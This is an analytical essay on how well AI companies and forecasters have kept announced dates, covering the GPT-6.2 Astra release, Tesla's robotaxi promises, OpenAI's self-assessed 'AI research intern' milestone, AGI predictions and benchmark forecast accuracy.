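OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) and Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) both support that date, although Infobae (2026) reports the 18th. OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on the planned day.

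That treats GPT-6.2 as a repaired GPT-6.1. If it was a separate model that OpenAI would have released in November anyway, it was not late, but one planned release never happened.

The wait hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Mynavi News reports that between September and November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on Artificial Analysis's index. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on a version of that index, ahead of Carbon's 60 but behind Fable's 65. Such competition gives a company a reason to release a model that only just fails its tests, so OpenAI's decision to hold one back is stronger evidence that it took the results seriously.

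When a release depends on a safety test, the company can meet its date only if the model is finished and passes in time. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of finishing a model by October and an 80% chance that the finished model passes. Its chance of releasing the model on time is 72%. Safety tests may delay more releases as models act more independently, so the punctual releases of 2025 could make later dates look more reliable than they are.

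### Chip shortages and changed promises

No delay in the table is known to have been caused mainly by a lack of computing power. OpenAI had a small delay of this kind in February 2025, when Altman said the company had run out of graphics chips. It released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and most other paying customers waited about a week.

Outsiders would often miss a larger shortage of computing power. If a company has only half the chips it needs for a training run, the run takes longer, and the company may report only that the model isn't ready. A performance problem can also lead to a shortage, because more training uses more chips. Gemini 3.5 Pro's second round of training, for example, must have used chips that Google could have put to other work.

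Redefinition can hide a delay or make it look smaller. The table contains three forms of it:

- **Adding a person.** Waymo in 2018 and Tesla in 2025 both opened services with a human monitor in the car. Counting these as driverless would cut Waymo's slip from 21 months to nothing, but Tesla's only from 61 months to 54.
- **Shrinking the area.** In 2019 Musk spoke of a million cars on the road. The 2027 offer to owners covers only parts of a few cities.
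- **Changing the name.** Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra have no release dates, so a list of released models would leave out both failures.

Companies may have good reasons for each of these changes. A safety driver protects passengers, and customers gain nothing when a company releases a disappointing model under the promised name.

### How large were the overruns?

The overrun ratios below count time from the announcement. The announcement date for GPT-6.1 Astra is unknown, so its time is counted from 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, until the release of the next version.

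| Case | Time allowed | Time taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's driverless service, promised in April 2019 | 20 months | 81 months | 4.0 |
| Grok 5, promised in August 2025 | About 5 months | 15 months by 10 November 2026, unfinished | Over 3 |
| The next version of Astra after GPT-6 | 58 days | 75 days | 1.3 |

The Tesla figure does not account for the number of cars. If the company meets its 2027 date for customers' cars, that part of the promise will have taken up to 98 months, a ratio of 4.9.

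Two of these ratios are far above the 1.2 to 1.5 typical of IT projects and weapons, but the comparison is unfair to the AI companies because their ratios are measured from the announcement, while those for IT projects and weapons are generally measured from the start of the work. Suppose a company has worked on a model for ten months when it promises to release the model in one more month, and it then needs two. The ratio is 2.0 if measured from the announcement, but 12/11, or about 1.1, if measured from the start of the work.

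The delay in months is therefore a better measure for announcements made shortly before a release. The new version of Astra was about half a month late, which few customers would remember a year later.

### Weeks ahead and years ahead

Ten announcements have come due. Companies kept four of the seven they made no more than about five months ahead, but did not fully keep any of the three they made about ten to twenty months ahead.

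Three cases can't establish a rule, especially since all three are about cars. A self-driving car must handle traffic and weather, and a mistake can kill someone, whereas a chatbot company can release a flawed model and improve it the next month. The long-range promises might have failed because they were about driving rather than because they were long-range.

There is still a good reason to expect short-range dates to be more reliable. As with NASA's projects, much of the uncertainty has gone by the time the company announces them. Tesla's recent expansion is a good example. On 21 October 2026 its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Dallas would be the next city to get the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel. Rides opened there on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla's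 other robotaxis had been driving around Dallas unsupervised since April, so the company already knew that its software could handle the city. (Elluswamy gave no date, which is why Dallas isn't in the table.)

Even at this stage, a company can decide that a working model isn't good or safe enough to sell, as happened with Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra. A test is only worth running if the model might fail it, so some of these late failures are unavoidable.

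Vague wording also makes short-range promises easier to keep. Altman said GPT-5 was "a few months" away, and it took four, but he could have claimed success at three or six. Excluding GPT-5 and the open-weight model, whose release window was a whole summer, companies met two of the other five short-range dates.

OpenAI set its goal for an AI research intern 11 months ahead and its goal for an automated researcher 29 months ahead, a longer lead time than for any date in the table that has already passed.

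### Why the misses are easier to remember

A list of well-known promises usually makes companies look less punctual than they are. Suppose companies make 100 dated announcements and miss 20 of them. If journalists report half of the misses and only 5% of the successes, readers will hear about ten misses and four successes. They will conclude that companies miss 71% of their dates, when the real figure is 20%.

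The table has this problem even though it includes successes. Musk's 2019 promise is famous because it failed so badly, while hardly anyone remembers that OpenAI released o3 when it said it would. Many other routine releases probably came out on time too.

Musk's companies account for three of the five misses. Of the six announcements from other companies, OpenAI kept three, OpenAI and Google missed one each, and Waymo met its date only with safety drivers. OpenAI's own record is therefore a better guide to its dates than Tesla's.

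Musk's record is more useful for judging his own next promise. He has said Tesla plans to eventually have two million Cybercabs in the United States. Kothari writes in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that the figure "deserves some skepticism" because Tesla has often promised large numbers and failed to deliver them. The plan has no date, so it can't be included in a table like this one.

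Other biases make companies look more punctual than they are. A cautious company may announce a model only on the day it goes on sale, so the public never learns of earlier delays. The October date for GPT-6.1 Astra might never have attracted attention if OpenAI had quietly moved it to November. Nobody outside the companies knows how many internal dates they miss, so it's unclear whether the true record is better or worse than the one in the table.

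### The AGI years

Executives have also given dates for AGI itself or something close to it. These are forecasts rather than promises, and each describes the goal differently.

| Executive | When | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | The year has passed, and few people would say it happened |
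| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | The year is nearly over, but he gave it as the earliest date |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | Powerful capabilities in the next 2–3 years | Due between January 2027 and January 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind | Autumn 2024 | AGI in as soon as 10 years | He brought the date forward within months |
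| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | AGI probably in 3–5 years | Due between 2028 and 2030 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | He gave no year |

Only Musk's forecast can be called a miss, and even that depends on the definition. Computers have been better than any person at arithmetic for decades, and by 2025 the best models could answer many science questions as well as specialists, but Musk didn't limit his claim to certain subjects. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-5, released that August, scored zero at storing new long-term memories.

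Amodei's first forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong. He gave only the earliest date the technology could arrive, so a later arrival wouldn't contradict it. His January 2025 forecast is more useful because it has an end date. He will have missed it if no system with the capabilities he meant exists by early 2028.

Hassabis's AGI forecast moved earlier rather than later. In autumn 2024 the earliest date he suggested was about 2034, but by January 2025 he thought 2028 to 2030 was likely. Several AI leaders became more optimistic that winter, after OpenAI reported that a new kind of model, trained to reason step by step, had done far better on hard science and mathematics. That was evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that the new dates are more accurate. A forecaster who moves a date by at least four years in a few months should probably give a wide range.

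All four had commercial reasons to sound optimistic, but their forecasts are still useful evidence because the men knew about results that outsiders hadn't seen. Anyone who accepts the forecasts for that reason has to explain why Musk, who had similar access, was wrong about 2025.

Greg Brockman suggested to reporters that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Axios. If he is right, these forecasts look much better. Musk would have missed by only about eight months, the year Amodei named as the earliest possibility would be correct, and Hassabis would have been too pessimistic even after he moved his date earlier.

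## Did OpenAI reach its September 2026 research milestone?

OpenAI probably reached its September 2026 milestone by its own definition, but outsiders can't confirm it. The company announced the date before it defined "AI research intern", and its headline figures don't cover the longest tasks mentioned in its definition.

A clear success would have been useful evidence, because companies announced three of the product dates in the record above about as far ahead as this milestone and didn't fully meet any of them.

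### What OpenAI promised

Altman and Pachocki presented the goals on a livestream on 28 October 2025. The intern would significantly speed up human research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. This description doesn't specify the intern's abilities, and a better search engine could have the same effect. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes Pachocki as saying the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", but that doesn't explain what the system would do either.

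In his post the next day, Altman warned that OpenAI might "totally fail" and wrote that the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. That was the only number in the goal apart from the date, and it measures how much the intern would cost to run, not how good it would be. Altman didn't say which tasks the intern should complete, how often, or who would check.

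Journalists interpreted the March 2028 goal differently. The Information expected systems that could do "more advanced AI research" than an intern. The Decoder described a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described the goal as original research from start to finish.

In March 2026, Pachocki described the intern more specifically as a system that could take over jobs a person would need a few days to finish, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. The 2028 researcher would be a group of AI agents that could work independently on hard problems in subjects from mathematics to economics, although people would still be "in charge and setting the goals".

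### The goal for 2028 gets softer, then firmer

In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki were more cautious about March 2028, writing that OpenAI "may" by then have "a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems "in tandem" with its own researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interprets this as OpenAI backing away from fully autonomous research by 2028.

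| | Intern, due September 2026 | Researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speeds up human research, runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | A "true automated AI researcher" |
| March 2026 | Takes on tasks that would take a person a few days | A group of agents that tackles hard problems independently, with people setting the goals |
| June 2026 | Not mentioned | AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, in tandem with people |
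| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | An automated researcher that works under human supervision |

OpenAI's retreat was smaller than it looks, because "fully autonomous" was The Decoder's phrase and Pachocki had already said in March that people would stay in charge. He and Altman still listed building an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals.

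But the June version would be much easier to meet. A company could have AI do a quarter of its research by giving it thousands of small jobs, even if no system could run a project. OpenAI's rival Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. If 26% counts as a significant fraction, a company could have met the June version more than a year and a half early.

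In September OpenAI went back to promising an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and didn't repeat the sentence about a fraction. It has now published a hard version and an easy version of the same goal, and in March 2028 it could choose which one to be judged by. This differs from the simplest kind of milestone redefinition, in which a planner lowers the pass mark.

OpenAI announced a date for the intern first and defined the milestone later, which is another kind of redefinition. Pachocki's definition in March at least came well before the deadline. In September OpenAI added that the tasks should be "well-defined" and that the system would work "under human direction". These conditions may only spell out what delegating a task involves, but they could also exclude much of the work, since a researcher may spend two days deciding exactly what to test and one day testing it.

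### The claim of 6 September

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Three weeks later, at the company's developer conference, Altman said "We now have an AI research intern" without that qualification. Constantin (2026) used his sentence as a headline.

Most of the published figures measured how much OpenAI's staff used agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug still adds one agent-workday to the total.

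The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects.

OpenAI also found that each person who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Some of that increase may have come from growth in computing power over the same period.

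Falling attendance at office hours may be better evidence. Several teams held these sessions to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as an anecdote, but it suggests that agents were giving help that people used to give.

The most relevant measurements tracked whether agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. That figure counts a one-line correction the same as an hour spent rewriting the agent's plan.

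OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make the agents look better than they were. For example, if 50 of 100 tasks with clear outcomes succeeded, the reported success rate would be 50%. If another 25 tasks had unclear outcomes and all of them failed, the true rate would be 40%.

### The figures of 18 November

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed tasks on their own:

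| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that they succeeded 72% of the time when answering technical questions and 29% when building environments for training and testing models.

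OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement since March may have come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks in both March and October. If a fifth of their tasks in March are monitoring and the rest are coding, their overall success rate is 36%. If three-fifths are monitoring in October, the rate is 58%, even though the agents haven't improved.

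The figures could also understate how much the agents improved, because researchers may give agents harder problems as they come to trust them. OpenAI had reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this, because some four-hour tasks are much harder than others.

By October each researcher was also running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae. That is about eight per working day in a five-day week. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that growth in research activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

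### Why these figures don't settle the question

OpenAI claimed that its system, under human direction, could do some tasks that take a few days. The November figures cover tasks that take a day or less, done without human help.

Agents that fail at most one-day tasks when working alone could still complete three-day tasks with a researcher's help. Suppose a three-day task consists of four six-hour steps, and an agent has a 35% chance of completing each step without help. Its chance of completing all four is about 1.5%. If a researcher checks each step and corrects the agent's mistakes, and this raises the chance per step to 90%, the chance of completing the whole task rises to about 66%.

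OpenAI also claimed only that the system "can" carry out such tasks, without saying how often. A system that succeeds once in twenty attempts would arguably meet that claim, but few people would find it useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam applies a much stricter standard of 80% success. He estimates from OpenAI's data that its agents meet this standard only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Three eight-hour days are 90 times as long as that. His comparable estimate for Google's agents is about nine minutes.

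Naam's figure is a good reason not to let these agents work on a three-day project unsupervised. It doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI didn't promise 80% reliability or unsupervised work.

The figures can't confirm the claim either. The agents' progress on one-day tasks makes success on three-day tasks more likely, but longer projects add new problems. For example, an agent may misread an early result and then spend two days building on the mistake.

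### The case that OpenAI met its goal

Some AI systems were already doing tasks of the length the milestone called for. In March 2026, Pachocki said that AI could finish over a weekend the kind of experiments that used to take him a week of coding. He is not a neutral source, but he also acknowledged AI's limits, saying he wouldn't let it design a complex system by itself.

There is also outside evidence, though it concerns another company's model. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports a finding by the research organisation Epoch AI that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours at a cost of $251, could build a software package that would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The wide range shows that the human time is hard to estimate, but even two weeks is longer than "a few days". The job was software engineering rather than research, and one success doesn't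 show how often the model would succeed. Still, OpenAI claimed only that its system could do well-defined tasks, and building a specified piece of software is one.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to value their agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the company's latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. These answers are weaker evidence than they seem that the agents can do an intern's work, because many offices would also rather lose some staff than all their computers.

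Needing help doesn't disqualify the system, because human interns need help too. A manager who corrects an intern once during a day's work would probably be quite happy with them.

People still supplied most of the ideas, but this matters little for the 2026 goal because an intern can be useful without original ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of those working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Relying on people for ideas is more of a problem for the 2028 goal, because a researcher needs some original ideas to be useful.

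### The case that nobody outside can judge

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. A company in that position can get a favourable result without lying, by settling each unclear point in its own favour.

The most important unclear point is how much human direction the agent can receive. If a researcher divides a three-day task into twelve two-hour tasks and checks the result of each, the published definition would allow OpenAI to count the work as one long task and a sceptic to count it as twelve short ones.

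Outsiders also can't tell whether the number of GPUs was part of the milestone or only part of how OpenAI expected to reach it, because OpenAI's September definition doesn't mention GPUs.

An outside review could have answered some of these questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. Infobae reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with AI accounting for about 80% of the acceleration. METR measured the pace of progress, not whether AI could do an intern's work, but a similar team could have watched OpenAI's agents attempt fifty three-day tasks and counted the interventions. According to Naam, however, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report.

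The two cases are compatible. By September 2026, OpenAI very likely had agents that could finish some well-defined tasks of a few days with a researcher's help, which is all its definition requires. There is no good evidence that it had a system that could take a three-day assignment and usually return sound work on time, as some people might have expected. A record of whether OpenAI meets its deadlines should therefore list the milestone as "claimed on time, not independently checked". Counting it as a full success would reward OpenAI for choosing a goal that was hard to miss.

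### A rule for March 2028

OpenAI and its critics could avoid the same argument in 2028 by agreeing on a test now. OpenAI's September wording calls for a system that can advance deep learning and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) under human supervision. An outsider could test that as follows:

1. An organisation that OpenAI doesn't own or pay chooses 20 unanswered questions in these two fields and keeps them secret until the test. Experienced researchers estimate that each would take a skilled person at least a month.
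2. OpenAI chooses a system that exists on 31 March 2028 and doesn't change it afterwards. The system gets a one-page description of each question and a budget for computing power that the testers have set in advance.
3. A human supervisor may stop anything dangerous and approve spending, but may not suggest ideas, repair code or choose between results. The testers record every intervention.
4. Another team repeats the main experiment in each project. A project passes if the result holds up and at least two of three specialists judge it as good as a month's work by a competent researcher.
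5. OpenAI meets its goal if at least 10 of the 20 projects pass. The testers publish all 20 results by 30 September 2028. If OpenAI doesn't allow the test, the goal counts as missed.

The project length of a month is a judgement call, because OpenAI hasn't said how long the researcher's projects should be. They should be clearly longer than the intern's, or the second milestone would add little to the first. The pass mark of 10 is also debatable. OpenAI might reasonably argue for 8, or a critic for 15, as long as they settle on a number before the test.

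Twenty projects would be enough to separate a good system from a poor one, though luck would still matter. If each project is an independent trial, a system that can do 70% of such projects would pass the test about 98% of the time, and one that can do 30% would pass about 5% of the time. A system that can do exactly half would pass 59% of the time, so a score of 9 or 11 would be weak evidence either way.

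The third rule is the most important, because it defines what "under human supervision" allows. Without it, a supervisor could quietly do the hardest part of each project. It also makes the test stricter than anything OpenAI has promised, and the company could fairly object that real researchers discuss ideas with their colleagues. The testers could meet this objection by allowing, say, one hour of discussion a week and giving human researchers the same test and the same hour.

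Under the last rule, refusing the test counts as a miss, because otherwise any company that expected to fail would refuse. The rule may seem harsh, since OpenAI could have a capable system and good reasons not to give outsiders access to it.

OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on the same weekend as the September claim, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If OpenAI follows his advice and has no automated researcher by March 2028, the date will still have been wrong, and anyone who planned around it will be just as badly off as if OpenAI had tried and failed. The record should still give the reason, because stopping for safety shows something different about a company than failing does.

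The June version of the goal would need a different test, because it is about how much of its research OpenAI gives to AI rather than what the AI can do. An auditor could draw 200 finished research tasks at random from OpenAI's records, with longer tasks more likely to be drawn, and count how many were done mostly by AI. OpenAI would first have to say what share it considers "significant". It could pass one test and fail the other, for example if it built a capable AI researcher but restricted its use for security reasons, as it restricted work with Astra in August 2026.

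## Do forecasts of AI progress run early or late?

Forecasts of AI progress have run both early and late. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). By 2025 their typical benchmark forecast was fairly close, but AI companies earned almost twice as much as the forecasters expected. Several people who predicted AGI or a famous breakthrough by the end of 2025 were too early.

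Most of these forecasters had no product to deliver, so their record shows how predictable AI progress is rather than how well people deliver what they promise.

### What AI researchers expected

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2018 the research project AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The paper also identifies 19 surveys on the question, the first from 1972. The combined forecast in every survey was later than 2030, so it is too early to judge their accuracy unless AGI has already arrived.

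In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 296 gave usable forecasts. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. A similar survey in 2016 had given 2058, so human-level AI seemed about as far away in 2019 as it had three years earlier. By 2023, large language models had become much better, and that year's survey of AI researchers gave 2047.

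These dates depend partly on how the question is asked. Some respondents named the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and others gave the chance that it would exist within a certain number of years. The first group's timelines were 57% shorter, although the researchers warn that this result wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested.

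Both surveys also asked about nearer milestones, such as beating people at Atari video games or writing a bestselling novel. Adding up the probabilities shows how many milestones the respondents expected by a given date. For example, someone who gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance expects two of them to happen.

| Survey | Milestones expected by 1 January 2022 (95% confidence interval) | Milestones reached |
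|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 (1–7) | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 (0–4) | 1 |

Both groups were slightly too optimistic, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The two milestones that AI reached came sooner than expected. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of beating top poker players by mid-2021, and it did so in July 2019. They gave it the same chance of beating people at a set of Atari video games by late 2033, and it did so in March 2020. The 2019 respondents answered only about six months before the Atari result, but even they expected it in 2024.

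But looking only at these two milestones is misleading, because both had happened by 2022, and a milestone that ran very late would not have. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players at the game Angry Birds by about the middle of 2020, and it still hadn't done so at the start of 2022.

The 2016 survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, meaning a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. Some of the milestones not reached by 2022 may have been feasible by then but not seriously attempted.

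### Benchmark scores

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on four benchmarks, including MATH (mathematics contest problems) and MMLU (exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level). A year later, the scores on MATH and MMLU were higher than almost anything the forecasters had thought likely, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. Only one of the four scores fell short of the forecasts, on a test of whether AI can recognise images altered to fool it.

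Steinhardt then entered his own forecasts for the following year. Sarma and colleagues report that his forecasts and those of the crowd on the website Metaculus were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities best matched what happened. The superforecasters underestimated progress the most, so their skill at predicting subjects such as elections and wars, where they have excellent records, apparently didn't help much with AI.

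The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, found something similar in September 2025. It had asked AI experts and superforecasters to predict the best scores on three benchmarks by June 2025. The experts gave the actual outcome a 21.4% chance on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY, a reading test. The superforecasters gave these outcomes even lower chances.

None of these is a terrible miss, since events with a 21% chance should happen about one time in five. If the three results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 2% chance of all three happening. But a better language model tends to raise all three scores, so the results may count as one surprise rather than three.

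Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, published an analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus. It found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

By 2025, benchmark forecasts had become more accurate. In a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of that year:

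| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
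| Americans who call computers or technological advancement the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. (The starting values include o3, an OpenAI model announced while the survey was being prepared, where it had set a record.)

Some of the errors had little to do with AI's abilities. Several forecasters expected companies not to publish high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Some questions on SWE-bench Verified were faulty. Epoch AI doubted that this mattered much, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty questions may therefore have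 held scores down more than Epoch AI thought.

The error on revenue is more surprising, because these forecasters were unusually bullish about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey had given them an old starting figure, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true figure, which was at the high end of the growth respondents expected, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

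Some forecasts for 2026 have also been too low. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that her January forecast of AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked too conservative by early March.

### How fast is AI 2027 coming true?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they had tried to make it as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

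In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

OpenAI's market value shows how such a percentage can be calculated. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the group published the scenario. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months, until October. By the simplest calculation, OpenAI's value grew at a third of the scenario's pace.

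The group graded 15 predictions, averaged the results within each category, and combined the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. Counting each prediction equally would have given higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The group preferred averaging by category because it considers computing power a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

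The individual grades varied widely. Anthropic's best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, below the 85% the scenario had predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon on coding tasks grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph the group had published with the scenario. That graph turned out to contain an error.

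A pace of 65% corresponds to an overrun ratio of about 1.5, the same as for early Cold War weapons. In the scenario, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs from about month 21 to month 33 after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about month 32 to month 51, or from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The group thought even this was too early, because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. It moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

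The group graded its own predictions, as OpenAI did with its research intern, but it published them in advance, released a spreadsheet of the results, and pointed out its own error. It also acknowledged that one of its correct predictions was already true when the group made it.

Three of the forecasters, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, repeated the exercise in August 2026 in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This time the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecasts.

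It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from faster progress. The group had dropped its oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and one of those, SWE-bench Verified, had been among the scenario's clearest misses. But it also dropped predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace.

Predictions about governments and the public were less accurate. In the scenario, China had brought its AI companies together under state direction by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The scenario's biggest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.

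### The surprise of November 2026

Three months later, the group decided that progress was ahead of the scenario on one important measure. It based this on METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

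Other forecasters were surprised too. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. It added that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

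Partly because of METR's report, all the forecasters in the group now expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to all its human researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

The group's dates had already moved several times. They got later during 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in about three months. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but someone planning around one of these dates should expect it to move again, possibly by a year or more.

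### Dates for AGI

Metaculus has two widely quoted questions about AGI, one about "weakly general" AI and one with a more demanding definition. Its medians moved in opposite directions during 2026:

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | February 2028 | August 2028 |
| General AI | July 2033 | October 2032 |

The February dates come second-hand from *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter that may have copied them earlier. The July dates come from Metaculus's list of questions. If both are right, in July forecasters put weakly general AI about as far away as they had in February, but general AI over a year closer. Neither question has resolved, so these changes don't show whether the forecasts were too early or too late.

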